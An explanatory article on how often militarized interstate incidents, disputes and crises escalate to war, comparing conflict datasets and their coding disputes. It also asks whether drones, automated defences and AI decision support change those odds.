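# How often military incidents escalate, and whether autonomous systems change the odds

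## What counts as a military incident, and what counts as escalation?

A military incident is a single threat, display or use of military force by one state against another, such as a warship ramming a patrol boat, a fighter crossing a border or a missile crew shooting down an aircraft. Scholars of international conflict count these incidents to find out how often one grows into something larger. Two incidents near the Strait of Hormuz, seven years apart, are examples of what they count.

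In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft. President Trump ordered strikes on Iranian radar and missile batteries, then called them off when the planes were already in the air, according to the United States Institute of Peace.

In June 2026 a US Army Apache helicopter went down near Oman, and a US official blamed an Iranian attack drone (Stewart, Gebeily and Ramadan, *US launches new strikes on Iran after helicopter downed*, 2026). Both crew members survived, but within a day US forces struck Iranian air defences, ground control stations and radar sites, and Iran responded with missiles and drones (Brennan, *Iran live updates*, 2026).

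The first clash died down, and the second drew retaliation. But treating them as comparable cases would be rash, because the second happened during a war. The United States and Israel had begun large-scale strikes on Iran in February 2026, and a shaky ceasefire had been in force only since early April.

### The units

Much of the statistical work on this subject counts disputes rather than individual incidents. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, a dataset covering 1816 to 2014, groups linked incidents into disputes, though a dispute may consist of a single incident. It includes only acts that one state explicitly directs at another's government, officials, armed forces, property or territory. It also grades hostility, with a use of force at level 4 and war at level 5. Because repeated uses of force add up, a dispute can reach level 5 even if none of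 its incidents does, and there may then be no single clash that can be identified as the start of the war.

The political scientists Douglas Gibler and Steven Miller have published a corrected version of these data. Their unit, the confrontation, is equivalent to the dispute, but they keep wars and lesser clashes in one dataset, which makes it easier to calculate the share of clashes that became wars.

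The International Crisis Behavior project, another academic data collection, records a crisis when leaders see a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a higher chance of fighting. Whether a dispute is also a crisis therefore depends on what leaders thought at the time, and a quarrel over a seized fishing boat may never qualify. War means sustained combat between states with at least 1,000 battle deaths, unless a source uses another threshold.

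These categories roughly nest. Disputes are made up of incidents, some disputes are serious enough to be crises, and some crises end in war. Crises fit this pattern least well because leaders can feel threatened and short of time before any military incident occurs.

A base rate is the share of a defined class of events that ends in a defined outcome, so a figure for how often incidents escalate is meaningless unless both are defined. In the two Hormuz cases, the rate is one in two if the outcome is an American strike in return, and zero in two if it is an American death. If the outcome is the outbreak of war, the rate is zero in one, because the war had already begun before the Apache case, which must therefore be excluded. A yes-or-no outcome also doesn't show how close an incident came to escalating. The Global Hawk case counts as zero under all three definitions, although DW's *Trump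 called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019) reports that Trump said he had stopped the strike ten minutes before it was due.

The escalation rate also depends on whether we count disputes or incidents. If a dispute with twenty incidents ends in war, the rate is one war per dispute or one per twenty incidents. Counting each pair of opposed states separately raises the number of disputes in the Correlates of War data for 1993 to 2001 from about 300 to more than 500. The project has systematically coded individual incidents only since 1993, so nobody can use its data to calculate a per-incident rate for the Cold War.

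Deciding which actions were responses to an incident can be even harder. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, notes that Russia publicly ignored Turkey's shootdown of a Russian drone in October 2015. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Most people would call that retaliation, but a strict count of force by one state against another could miss it because the rebels were not Turkish forces.

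Sometimes even the order of events is unclear. On 7 November 2026 Iranian state television reported that Iran had shot down two American MQ-9 drones over Qeshm Island, in the Strait of Hormuz. The day before, Trump had said that US forces had carried out "minor" strikes on Iranian air defences, according to Xinhua's *Iran shoots down 2 U.S. drones over Qeshm Island* (2026). Either action may have been a response to the other, or the two may have been unrelated. A researcher who counts any use of force within a week as a response will record an exchange, while one who requires a stated link will record separate incidents. Other events barely become public. CBS News' *Iran downed at least 2 unmanned American aircraft in recent days* (2026), published that September, was based on officials who were not authorised to speak publicly.

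### What makes a clash an escalation

Specialists say a conflict escalates when it grows in intensity or scope in a way that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of escalation, which is just that things get worse. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller, Medeiros and colleagues, 2008), a study for the US Air Force by the research institute RAND, sets out this definition, and RAND's *Understanding Escalation* (2025) keeps the same wording.

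An act counts as escalation if it crosses a threshold, but thresholds exist in the minds of the people involved, so one side can believe that a conflict has escalated while the other, with the same facts, does not. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Lin-Greenberg quotes, wrote in 1966 that thresholds "distinguish new activity from more of the same activity". For example, once Germany had introduced poison gas in the First World War, neither side saw Allied gas attacks as a significant further step.

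Retaliation and escalation are therefore separate outcomes, and a state can hit back and leave the conflict at about the same level. US Central Command called its strikes of June 2026 "a proportional response", and Trump told a newspaper that the loss of the helicopter "wasn't a big deal". In 2019 he also cited proportionality when he decided against a strike, saying that the 150 deaths his generals expected would have been out of proportion to the loss of a drone. Whether the 2026 exchange counts as escalation depends on whether Washington or Tehran thought it had crossed a line, and public statements are poor evidence of what they thought.

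Escalation can also be classified as vertical or horizontal. Vertical escalation is a rise in intensity, through new weapons, new kinds of target or more frequent attacks; the German gas attacks are an example. Horizontal escalation is geographic spread, as when Iraq fired missiles at Israel during the 1991 Gulf War, hoping to draw it in. Some steps fit neither label well, such as enlarging war aims or loosening the rules that protect civilians. Morgan and colleagues call these political escalation. They also concede that the labels explain little, since bombing closer and closer to an enemy capital could be vertical, horizontal or both.

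The best-known model of escalation is the ladder that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. It has 44 rungs, from the first signs of a crisis up to all-out nuclear war, and more than half of them involve nuclear weapons. Only a handful concern conventional fighting, so the ladder barely distinguishes a strike cancelled in the air from one carried out. More seriously, it relies on the assumption that both sides see the same rungs in the same order and agree on which one they occupy. It also implies that escalation takes effort because, as Morgan and colleagues put it, "you cannot fall up a ladder". They prefer the image of a treacherous mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

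Escalation can also happen in steps that nobody notices. General Douglas MacArthur's advance towards the Yalu River, on the border between North Korea and China, led to China's entry into the Korean War in late 1950. RAND treats China's entry as the cumulative result of a series of moves that might each have looked minor. A rate per incident describes such a case poorly, because anyone calculating it has to divide the escalation among many events or attribute it all to the last one.

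People slide down the mountainside in three ways.

In **deliberate escalation**, the simplest kind, a state knowingly crosses a threshold. Germany did so in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to break the stalemate. It had considered the risk but misjudged it. Britain fought on, and the United States entered the war far sooner than Germany had expected.

**Inadvertent escalation** happens when one side acts deliberately but doesn't foresee the effect on the other side. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target only because they suited the target. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders had not seen cruise missiles in that conflict before and considered their use a major escalation.

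**Accidental escalation** results from a mistaken or unauthorized act. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near Qeshm Island, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew fired deliberately, but by the American account, which Iran disputes, they had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter.

Morgan and colleagues recommend deterrence against deliberate escalation, clear statements about thresholds against inadvertent escalation, and training, discipline and rules of engagement against accidental escalation. But the three can look alike to the state on the receiving end. RAND warns that when a state inadvertently crosses an opponent's threshold, the opponent will more likely than not presume it was deliberate, especially in a war or an intense crisis.

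### Who or what decides to fire

An uncrewed system, or drone, is any vehicle with nobody aboard, whether a person steers it remotely or software does. It need not be a weapon. In the Apache incident, a US Navy surface drone found and rescued the two crew. Debates about machines and escalation often conflate four kinds of technology, which differ in where the decision to fire is made.

A person decides whether a **remotely piloted aircraft**, such as the MQ-9, fires. The crew sit in a ground station, see through the aircraft's sensors and release its weapons under orders, much as they would from a cockpit. The difference is that the owner risks losing an aircraft but not its crew. More than 80 countries operate aerial drones, Lin-Greenberg notes, and many of these aircraft carry only cameras and other sensors. Only Iran made a decision to fire when it shot down the Global Hawk.

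**Automated defences** protect a ship, base or city against incoming missiles, aircraft or shells. The Phalanx gun on US warships, for example, can find, track and shoot at a missile by itself. A person switches on the automatic mode beforehand and may be able to interrupt it, but the software determines when to fire because a human operator would often be too slow.

An **autonomous weapon** is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A person decides to launch it and sets limits, such as an area and a type of target. The software then picks the particular object and the moment to attack, perhaps long after the launch and far from anyone who could call it off. Read literally, this definition also includes the Phalanx in automatic mode. In practice, a defensive gun shoots at things coming towards it, within a few kilometres and with its crew close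 by, whereas a weapon that searches for targets can spread a clash to a new place.

**AI decision support** is software that gives people warnings, target lists, assessments or recommended actions. It does not fire weapons, and a person decides whether to act. That person may be swayed by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Chernavskikh and Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) argued in 2025 that an opaque recommendation can tilt a decision-maker towards acting, and that such systems may shorten the time for decision in a crisis. Both points are arguments about risk and are not based on an observed crisis.

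These categories are hard to apply from the outside. US officials attributed the loss of the Apache to a "one-way attack drone", a term that covers both weapons that a person steers to impact and weapons that find their own targets. If a person steered the drone, that person chose to attack a crewed helicopter. If software chose the target, the people who launched the drone may not have intended to attack the helicopter, and its loss may have been an accident.

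### Two quantities

Any of these technologies could change how many incidents occur, how likely each one is to escalate, or both, and the two can move in opposite directions. Lin-Greenberg starts from a common argument in the literature that leaders will send drones on missions for which they would not risk a crew, which should mean more incidents. He then proposes that a state that loses a drone should feel less anger, and less need to weaken its rival, than a state that loses a crewed aircraft, so each incident should be less likely to escalate. He calls this remote-controlled restraint. Other technologies might affect only the number of incidents or only the risk of escalation. A defensive battery that fires at the wrong aircraft adds an incident that nobody ordered. Software that gives a head of government an exaggerated estimate of a threat may make an existing incident more dangerous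 without adding a new one.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) defines escalation risk for military officers as both the probability and the consequence of an enemy responding with more intense force or widening the confrontation. A technology that made small reprisals common and large ones rare would raise the probability of escalation and lower its consequence. Whether that made the world safer would depend on how many incidents there were to begin with.

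## How often do disputes and crises become wars?

Roughly one in twenty militarized disputes became a war between 1816 and 2014, while about one in six international crises since 1945 did. Both rates can be right because the two lists include different kinds of events. Much of the gap disappears when we compare disputes and crises of similar seriousness.

### How incidents become disputes

*The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0* (Maoz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) explains how the Correlates of War Project's coders group incidents into disputes. Two incidents belong to the same dispute if they share participants, a location and at least one issue, and occur no more than six months apart. The states may respond to each other's actions, or one may act repeatedly while the other does nothing. An incident after a longer gap starts a new dispute. The coders must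 use judgement, especially when several states are involved, though about 85 percent of disputes have just one state on each side.

Disputes range from a single exchange of fire to the confrontation between Israel and Lebanon, which is one case lasting from 1993 to 2014 in Gibler and Miller's version of the data. Each dispute counts once when we calculate the share that became wars.

The definition also requires an act to be deliberate, overt and sanctioned by a government. Strictly speaking, an accidental collision between two warships doesn't start a dispute, and neither does an attack whose sponsor stays hidden. The dispute starts only if a government threatens or uses force in response. This complicates research on accidental escalation, because the data can include the response to an accident but omit the accident itself, and they leave out accidents that drew no such response.

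Version 5.0 of the CoW-MID data contains 2,436 disputes, according to peacesciencer's *Abbreviated CoW-MID Dispute-level Data (v. 5.0)*, part of the documentation for a software package that conflict researchers use. A dispute that turns into a war stays on this list at the highest level of hostility, but the project records the war in a separate dataset. The two datasets have never matched well. Some wars are linked to several disputes, and some disputes end before the war they are linked to begins.

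### One list for wars and lesser clashes

Gibler and Miller made their single list to remove that mismatch. In *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (2023), they describe reapplying the project's original rules to the historical record and correcting thousands of errors.

Some of Gibler and Miller's decisions change the escalation rate, most clearly for the Second World War. The older data list a dispute between Germany and Belgium from November 1939 to the German invasion of May 1940, then list Belgium again as a participant in the world war, so the same incidents count twice. Gibler and Miller merge the Belgian dispute and the separate Dutch, Luxembourgish, American, Russian and Thai entries into a single confrontation for the whole war.

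They also leave out cases in which a state acted only against private citizens and the other government did no more than protest. *Codebook for Protest-Dependent Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816-2014* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) lists such cases as seizures of fishing boats, attacks on merchant ships and airliners, and pursuits of rebels across a border. By definition, the other government never answered with force, so none of these cases could have become a war. Leaving them out raises the share of the remaining cases that did. *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Dataset, 1816-2014* (Gibler and Miller, 2024) reports that the search for missing cases also added 108 conflicts to the record.

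*The Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) Codebook, 1816-2014* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) describes a second dataset, which records the individual incidents, or "events", within the confrontations. The political scientist Miles Williams counts 28,011 events in *The Data*, a chapter of his online course book on conflict research. That is about fifteen per confrontation, but the average is misleading because the world wars contributed events at a higher rate than any border quarrel could.

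Both datasets, like the older one, grade hostility on five levels. Level 1 means a state took no military action. Jordan has this grade in the older data for the 1991 Gulf War, where it is listed on Iraq's side although it only received threats. The other four levels cover the actions below. The third column counts confrontations by the highest level any state reached, from Gibler and Miller (2023), *Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Data Set*. The last column counts single events, from *The Data*.

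| Level | Actions | Confrontations that peaked here | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Threat of force | Threats to use force, blockade, occupy territory or declare war | 62 (3.3%) | 1,171 (4.2%) |
| 3. Display of force | Show of force, alert, mobilization, border fortification, border violation | 591 (31.4%) | 7,310 (26.1%) |
| 4. Use of force | Blockade, occupation, seizure, attack, clash | 1,126 (59.9%) | 15,059 (53.8%) |
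| 5. War | Battle | 102 (5.4%) | 4,471 (16.0%) |

Flying a plane across a border without firing is level 3, and shooting it down with a missile is level 4. But the levels do not measure danger. Gibler and Miller point out that the 1962 blockade in the Cuban Missile Crisis could have led to a global war, while some of the clashes in their data were about goats and mules that had wandered across a border. Both are level 4. They also dislike the common practice of studying only clashes in which someone died, because it excludes the missile crisis, which they record as having no fatalities.

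### The share of disputes that became wars

Of the 1,881 confrontations in the summary, 102 (5.4 percent) reached level 5. A battle in these data is a sustained fight between organised armed forces, and it need not reach the usual threshold for war of 1,000 battle deaths. Gibler and Miller give low and high estimates of battle deaths for every confrontation. On the low estimates, 79 confrontations (4.2 percent) passed that threshold, and on the high estimates, 99 (5.3 percent) did.

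The percentage depends about as much on the choice of total as on the choice of threshold. The codebook for the protest cases, written by the same two scholars and dated nine days before the summary, lists 2,202 confrontations rather than 1,881, and neither document explains the difference. With the larger total, the 102 wars make up 4.6 percent. Dividing them by the 2,436 disputes in the Correlates of War data would give 4.2 percent, but that figure is rough because the wars and disputes come from different datasets. All of these results lie between 4 and 5.5 percent, so "about one in twenty" is a fair summary, and the data don't justify adding a decimal place.

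Most confrontations don't come close to war. No soldier died on either side in 1,303 of the 1,881, or 69 percent, and 25 or fewer died in most of the remaining 578. Between 14 and 17 percent of the fatal confrontations went on to pass a thousand deaths, so the death of even one soldier puts a confrontation in a much more dangerous group. This isn't evidence that the first death causes the rest, because the fatal group necessarily includes every war and leaves out the many confrontations in which no soldier died.

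The rate has also varied widely over time. Williams calculates the share for each decade in *Uncertainty*, another chapter of his course book, using an earlier version of Gibler and Miller's corrected data. In the worst decade, nearly a quarter of new disputes reached the level of war, but in many decades the share was far smaller.

The overall figure is weighted towards recent decades, because the record contains many more disputes from them. Half of the confrontations in the Gibler and Miller summary began in 1974 or later, so a violent decade in the nineteenth century, when there were few disputes, hardly changes the average. The summary doesn't separate wars before and after 1945, so its figures can't readily be compared with the post-war crisis figures. One in twenty is an average over two centuries, and the rate for this century may be higher or lower.

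### How often crises reach full-scale war

The most recent International Crisis Behavior Project data, version 16, covers 512 international crises from 1918 to 2021 and 1,131 crisis actors. A crisis actor is a state whose leaders perceived a threat, limited time to respond and a higher chance of fighting. The project groups the states involved into one international crisis, which begins when the first state's leaders perceive all three conditions and ends when the last state's leaders no longer do. The United States, the Soviet Union and Cuba, for example, are the three actors in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

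A crisis can be counted even if only one side believes it is in one. In an earlier version of the data, covering 1918 to 1994, the political scientists Joseph Hewitt and Jonathan Wilkenfeld identified 109 of these one-sided crises, in which the state's adversary did not believe it was in a crisis.

The project grades the violence in each crisis as none, minor clashes, serious clashes or full-scale war. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao 2026), an article for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, gives the distribution since 1945. Full-scale war was the outcome in 17 percent of crises. About a third stopped at minor clashes, and the rest divided about equally between serious clashes and no violence at all.

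Including the years before 1945 raises the figure. *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) uses 470 crises from 1918 to 2015, of which 372 stopped short of full-scale war and 98 (21 percent) did not. The figure is most likely higher because this period includes the 1930s and the Second World War.

The event that sets off a crisis, which the project's researchers call the trigger, makes a large difference to what follows. Rao combines the two most violent outcomes, serious clashes and full-scale war:

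| What triggered the crisis | Share reaching serious clashes or war, since 1945 |
|---|---|
| A violent act, direct or indirect | 61% |
| A nonviolent military move, such as a mobilization | 19% |
| A verbal, political or economic act | 23% |

Crises triggered by troop movements seem to have led to serious fighting no more often than those triggered by words. Violent triggers led to it more often, and a shootdown or a ramming would belong with them in the first row. But 61 percent shouldn't be read as the chance that such an incident gets out of hand, because the outcome includes serious clashes that stayed well short of war. Violent triggers also range from shots at a border post to full invasions, such as Iraq's attack on Kuwait in 1990, where serious fighting was already under way when the crisis began.

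A statistical model that Iakhnis and James fitted to the 470 crises gives a smaller estimate. With five other features held constant, including the region, the number of states involved and whether the conflict was long-running, a violent trigger raised the probability of full-scale war by 5.5 percentage points. The two results are compatible, because Iakhnis and James use a narrower outcome than Rao and present their model as an illustration, without testing its robustness. Still, part of the raw gap between violent and peaceful triggers probably reflects where violent triggers occur and which states they involve.

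### Crises that almost happened

In many incidents, leaders perceive a threat and limited time to respond, but not a heightened chance of hostilities. Iakhnis and James call such an episode a near crisis, and their dataset contains 86 of them from 1918 to 2015.

To find cases, the research team searched news archives month by month, with two people working independently on each month. They discarded about half of the candidates, read academic histories on the rest, and added about a quarter of those to the dataset. They sent a few disputed cases to an outside expert on the region.

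The list includes some of the best-known air incidents of the past century: the Soviet Union's shootdowns of an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and a Korean airliner in 1983, the *Vincennes* case of 1988, and the collision of an American surveillance plane with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. Although 290 people died in the *Vincennes* case, the coders judged that neither Washington nor Tehran thought fighting had become more likely. As coded here, none of these four episodes is among the 470 crises used to calculate the 21 percent.

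The data don't show how many near crises turned into crises, because Iakhnis and James included only near crises that never went further. The recorded conversion rate is therefore zero out of 86. If every one of the 470 crises had begun as a near crisis, and the team had found every near crisis that fizzled out, the rate would be 470 out of 556, or 85 percent. But some crises may have had no earlier stage, because leaders perceived all three conditions at once. The team also expects to have missed some near crises, particularly in the early decades, because mild episodes seldom make headlines. Iakhnis and James planned to code the near-crisis phase of known crises next, which would make it possible to estimate the conversion rate.

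### One border shooting, counted as an incident, a dispute and a crisis

If soldiers of one state fire across a border and kill two soldiers of its neighbour, our estimate of the chance of war depends on which list we assign the shooting to.

**As an incident**, it is one event at level 4. It counts as an attack if researchers can establish who fired first and as a clash if they can't. The event data include 23,540 events below the level of a battle. Dividing the 102 wars by that number gives 0.4 percent, or about one war for every 230 incidents. Counting only uses of force gives 0.7 percent.

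These per-incident rates, however, follow a convention of crediting each war to exactly one incident. We could instead count the share of incidents that belonged to a confrontation that reached war at some point. That share would be much higher, since wars include many lesser attacks, such as submarine attacks on shipping. We want the chance that a peacetime incident leads to war, which neither number quite measures. Estimating it would require removing every event that took place after the war had begun. This looks feasible, at least approximately, because the order of events within each confrontation is partly recorded.

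**As a dispute**, the shooting starts from the general rate of 5.4 percent of disputes becoming wars. It also reached the use of force, and 102 of the 1,228 confrontations that got at least that far became wars, or 8.3 percent. Because two soldiers died, the rate for fatal confrontations applies, which is between 14 and 17 percent.

**As a crisis**, the shooting has a 17 percent chance of reaching full-scale war, and a 61 percent chance of reaching at least serious clashes, since the trigger was violent. But it counts as a crisis only if the leaders of at least one of the two states see it as one. If they treat it as the work of nervous conscripts and open an inquiry, it is not included in the crisis data.

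| The shooting treated as | Comparison group | Outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident | 23,540 events below battle level, 1816–2014 | War, credited to one incident | 0.4% |
| A dispute | 1,881 confrontations, 1816–2014 | War (a sustained battle) | 5.4% |
| A dispute with military deaths | 578 confrontations, 1816–2014 | At least 1,000 battle deaths | 14–17% |
| A crisis | Crises since 1945 | Full-scale war | 17% |
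| A crisis with a violent trigger | Crises since 1945 | Serious clashes or war | 61% |

As in the example, two soldiers died in a real case that Iakhnis and James list as a near crisis between Greece and Albania. The soldiers were Albanian, and Iakhnis and James date the killing to November 1994. They could find no clear deadline for a response and no clear end, only tensions that faded. The episode doesn't count towards the 17 or the 21 percent.

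### Why the crisis rate is several times the dispute rate

The confrontation data contain 102 wars among 1,881 cases, and the crisis data contain 98 among 470. The war counts are similar partly by coincidence, because the confrontation data cover two centuries and the crisis data only one. But the long-run war rates differ mostly because the cases missing from the crisis data are mainly ones that were never likely to become wars.

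Its entry rule has this effect by design, because leaders must already think that fighting has become more likely. Leaders know things that no dataset records, such as their own intentions and the reports of their intelligence services. If they judge danger any better than chance, the cases that frightened them will turn out worse on average than the cases that didn't.

A rough calculation supports this. If 5.4 percent of disputes and 21 percent of crises became wars, and every war passed through a crisis, then about a quarter of disputes must have become crises. The frequencies of the two kinds of event are roughly consistent with that. About 23 new confrontations have begun each year since 1974, and crises have averaged about five a year since 1918, which makes roughly one crisis for every five confrontations. This comparison is only a loose check, because the periods differ and the two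 lists don't match case by case.

If we exclude disputes in which nobody died, the share that become wars rises to between 14 and 17 percent, close to the rate for crises. The two groups are not the same, since the Cuban Missile Crisis would be in one and not the other. But selecting cases by either deaths or fear removes most of the harmless ones and raises the rate by a similar amount.

Selection may not explain the whole gap. The crisis project grades how violent a crisis became, not whether it started a new war. Of the 470 crises that Iakhnis and James analyse, 67 took place within a protracted conflict that already involved long war, and these were far more likely than others to reach full-scale war. In some of them, large-scale fighting was presumably under way before the crisis started. The June 2026 exchange over the lost Apache would raise the same problem. The 17 percent figure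 is therefore probably too high as an estimate of how often a crisis starts a war between states at peace.

The rate also falls if we widen the comparison group. Rao notes that most published models of conflict include every pair of countries in the world, and for a random pair, such as Indonesia and Bolivia, the chance of war in a given year is almost nil. Rao advises starting with cases that have already reached the same stage as the current one. For a government in an acute confrontation, that means using the crisis rate.

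On the day of a shootdown or a collision, the dispute rate is usually a better starting point than the crisis rate. The crisis rate applies only if leaders on at least one side expect fighting, and the coders concluded that they did not in the U-2, *Vincennes* and Hainan cases. Using the dispute rate requires a much weaker assumption. News of deaths, an ultimatum or a mobilization would be a reason to revise the estimate.

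## How far can the recorded rates be trusted?

The estimate that about one dispute in twenty becomes a war depends little on which version of the data is used. Two teams of political scientists spent years arguing over thousands of entries, but both versions give a rate between about 4 and 6 percent. The record is much less reliable for estimating the rate for a narrower class of event, such as drone shootdowns, or for comparing two classes. These estimates rest on too few cases, and incidents missing from the record affect them more than errors in it.

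### The quarrel over the dispute data

Gibler, Miller and Little, in *An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) Dataset, 1816-2001* (2016), describe a five-year attempt to retrace the Correlates of War coders' work. They recommended dropping 251 disputes, over a tenth of the dataset, because they could find no threat, display or use of force in the historical record or because the dispute duplicated another. They linked 75 disputes to other cases and could not identify 19 at all. A later version, *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, raises the suggested removals to 373, almost 15 percent of disputes, and corrects more than 72 percent of the data, according to its download page. Many of the corrections are minor, but some change the dates, the number of deaths or the level of hostility.

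Other cases are real but arguably don't belong in the data. Gibler and Little (2016), in *Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816–2001*, count 319 disputes that rest only on a government's protest over the treatment of its private citizens. The older data include these disputes because exceptions in the coding rules allow the seizure of a trawler to count as a militarized dispute if a government sends a diplomatic note about it. Some of the cases in which soldiers chased rebels across a border are even odder, because the government on the other side was cooperating with the soldiers.

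The worst gaps for an escalation rate are in the death counts. More than 280 disputes in the older data have no usable figure, according to the University of Alabama's *Do Not Select on Fatal Conflicts!*, an essay on the website of Gibler and Miller's project. One reason is that coders had to assign deaths to brackets. If they knew only that between 20 and 30 soldiers had died, and one bracket ended at 25, they entered a missing value. Most researchers then drop the dispute. Gibler's team investigated these cases and found almost forty with at least 100 deaths, seventeen with at least 500 and eleven with more than 999. Four of the eleven were already in the Correlates of War Project's list of wars. Only 79 to 99 confrontations passed a thousand deaths in two centuries, so dropping these eleven removes more than a tenth of the wars.

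In *Updating The Militarized Interstate Dispute Data* (2020), the Correlates of War team accepted about 76 percent of the recommended drops and merges but argued that the errors seldom change what researchers conclude. Gibler, Miller and Little had rerun published studies on their corrected data and reported that several findings no longer held. The Correlates of War team also reran the studies, attributed some of the reversals to how its critics had set up their replications, and called the remaining differences "rare and modest in scope".

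In *Replication Data for: The Importance of Correct Measurement* (2021), Miller, Gibler and Little reply that the Correlates of War team had still not examined more than ten thousand changed values and that both of its replications contained substantial errors. The team defended its replications again in a two-page rejoinder, *The Militarized Interstate Dispute Dataset* (2020).

The two sides never resolved their disagreement. Gibler and Miller use the other team's estimates to calculate that the older data contain at least 2,588 errors for disputes and 5,913 for participants. They would trust the older data as a cross-check only for 2002 to 2014. Williams, who teaches with the corrected data, finds their case compelling but says in *The Data* that he has not validated either dataset himself. Few users could, because they would have to repeat years of archival work.

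### What the corrections do to the rate

The two teams argue mostly about what causes conflict, and errors affect a base rate less than they affect a statistical model of causes. The table applies the main corrections to the older data and uses the 102 wars in Gibler and Miller's data throughout.

| Disputes counted | Number | Share that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| All disputes in version 5.0 | 2,436 | 4.2% |
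| Without the 251 recommended drops | 2,185 | 4.7% |
| Without the 319 protest cases as well | 1,866 | 5.5% |

This calculation is rough because it assumes that none of the removed cases was a war and that no case is on both lists, and it ignores the conflicts that Gibler and Miller added. If the Correlates of War team's 76 percent acceptance rate applies evenly, the team accepted about 190 of the 251 drops, which gives an escalation rate of 4.5 percent. Accepting the drops still in dispute would change that rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the outcome of the dispute matters little. Whether to count seized fishing boats affects the rate several times more, and that is a question of definition that archival research can't settle.

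The protest cases may also explain why Gibler and Miller's documents give two totals for confrontations, 2,202 and 1,881. The difference of 321 is almost exactly the number of protest cases, so the larger total may still include them. This is a guess, and Gibler and Miller describe their data as excluding such cases.

*A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* reports that more than 30 percent of the 95 wars on the Correlates of War list need a correction to at least one of four entries: whether the war happened, who took part, who started it and how it ended. Only corrections to the first entry change the number of wars.

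Chance adds uncertainty of a similar size. If the 1,881 confrontations were independent and equally likely to escalate, the standard error would be √(0.054 × 0.946 ÷ 1,881), or about half a percentage point, and the 95 percent interval would run from 4.4 to 6.4 percent. That interval is probably too narrow, because the share of disputes reaching war has varied considerably from decade to decade.

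### Filters that remove the wrong cases

Even a perfectly coded list of disputes would include many that nobody expected to end in war. In May 1997 Canada seized four American boats in a quarrel over salmon quotas and released them after their captains appeared in court and paid a fine. The older data record this as a use of force. Gleditsch and Pickering (2014), in *Wars are becoming less frequent*, use the example to criticize two scholars who treated disputes as if they were wars. They also report that only 313 of the 1,553 disputes involving a use of force, about 20 percent, had any recorded deaths.

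A common remedy is to count only disputes in which a soldier died. This cuts Gibler and Miller's 2,202 confrontations to 532, and besides the Cuban Missile Crisis it removes the Berlin blockade and the Sudetenland crisis of 1938. (The zero for Cuba is itself odd. On 27 October 1962 a Soviet missile crew on the island shot down an American U-2 and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Had the coders counted him, the crisis would have passed the filter.)

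The filter keeps many trivial cases. In 1931 a Greek soldier crossed the border to tell Bulgarian troops that some mules had strayed, and the Bulgarians misunderstood him and shot him dead. In 1965 a stray flock of sheep led to a clash with Syrian forces in which two Turks died. The filter also keeps a more serious case from 1992, when two Peruvian fighters strafed an American C-130 transport that had apparently left its flight path, and one crew member was blown out of the plane.

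A filter that keeps only fatal incidents is close to useless for research on drones. Shooting down an aircraft with nobody aboard usually kills no one, so the filter would remove most drone shootdowns and keep many shootdowns of crewed aircraft. A comparison of the two would then set very few drone shootdowns against only those crewed shootdowns that killed someone.

Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist who studied long-run trends in war, preferred to count reciprocated disputes, in which both sides used force. This excludes the salmon boats without requiring a death. But Gibler and Miller consider the variable for reciprocation so unreliable that they left it out of their data. In their example, defenders repel a surprise ambush with deadly force. The older rules classify the dispute as not reciprocated, because the attacker clearly started it and the defenders' fire counts as part of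 the same incident. If historians can't establish who fired first, the rules classify the same fight as a clash, and the dispute counts as reciprocated by default.

Rebuilding the variable from the newer event data creates the opposite problem. For battles and clashes, the coders list the state with the lower country number first, as if it had acted alone. In the La Plata War of 1851 to 1852, Brazil began three lesser incidents and fought six battles with Argentina. Gibler and Miller point out that the whole war would be coded as not reciprocated, because Brazil's number (140) is lower than Argentina's (160).

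Even with better coding, a count of reciprocated disputes would leave out cases where the other side didn't fire back, and whether it fires back is part of what a study of escalation is trying to find out. The count would exclude the American decision not to strike after Iran shot down the Global Hawk in 2019, which is a clear case of restraint. The rate among the remaining cases measures how often an exchange of fire grows, but not how often a single shot leads to one.

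Gibler and Miller's own remedy, removing the protest cases, is the least damaging of these filters, but it shares this fault in a milder form. It keeps the seizure of a trawler in the data if a navy comes to the rescue, but drops it if the foreign ministry only complains. A researcher who wants to know what follows a seizure at sea needs both kinds of case. The safest course is to choose cases by what was known at the time of the incident, such as the target's type and location, and to report the rate with and without the doubtful ones.

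### Incidents that nobody recorded, and incidents that never happened

Historians overlook small incidents but not wars. The entire entry for one dispute in the older data is that Mozambique condemned Swaziland for a border violation, Swaziland promised better relations, and no further details were available. If Mozambique had kept quiet, there would be no entry. Other incidents are presumably missing because nobody complained, or because the only newspaper that reported them isn't in any archive the coders searched. Gibler and Miller also leave out any action they can't date to a month.

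Missing minor incidents make the recorded rate too high. If the 1,779 recorded confrontations that stopped short of war were only half of those that occurred, the true total, including wars, would be 3,660, and the rate would fall from 5.4 to 2.8 percent. Nobody knows what fraction is missing. It probably differs by region and period, so it can create false trends as well as distort the average.

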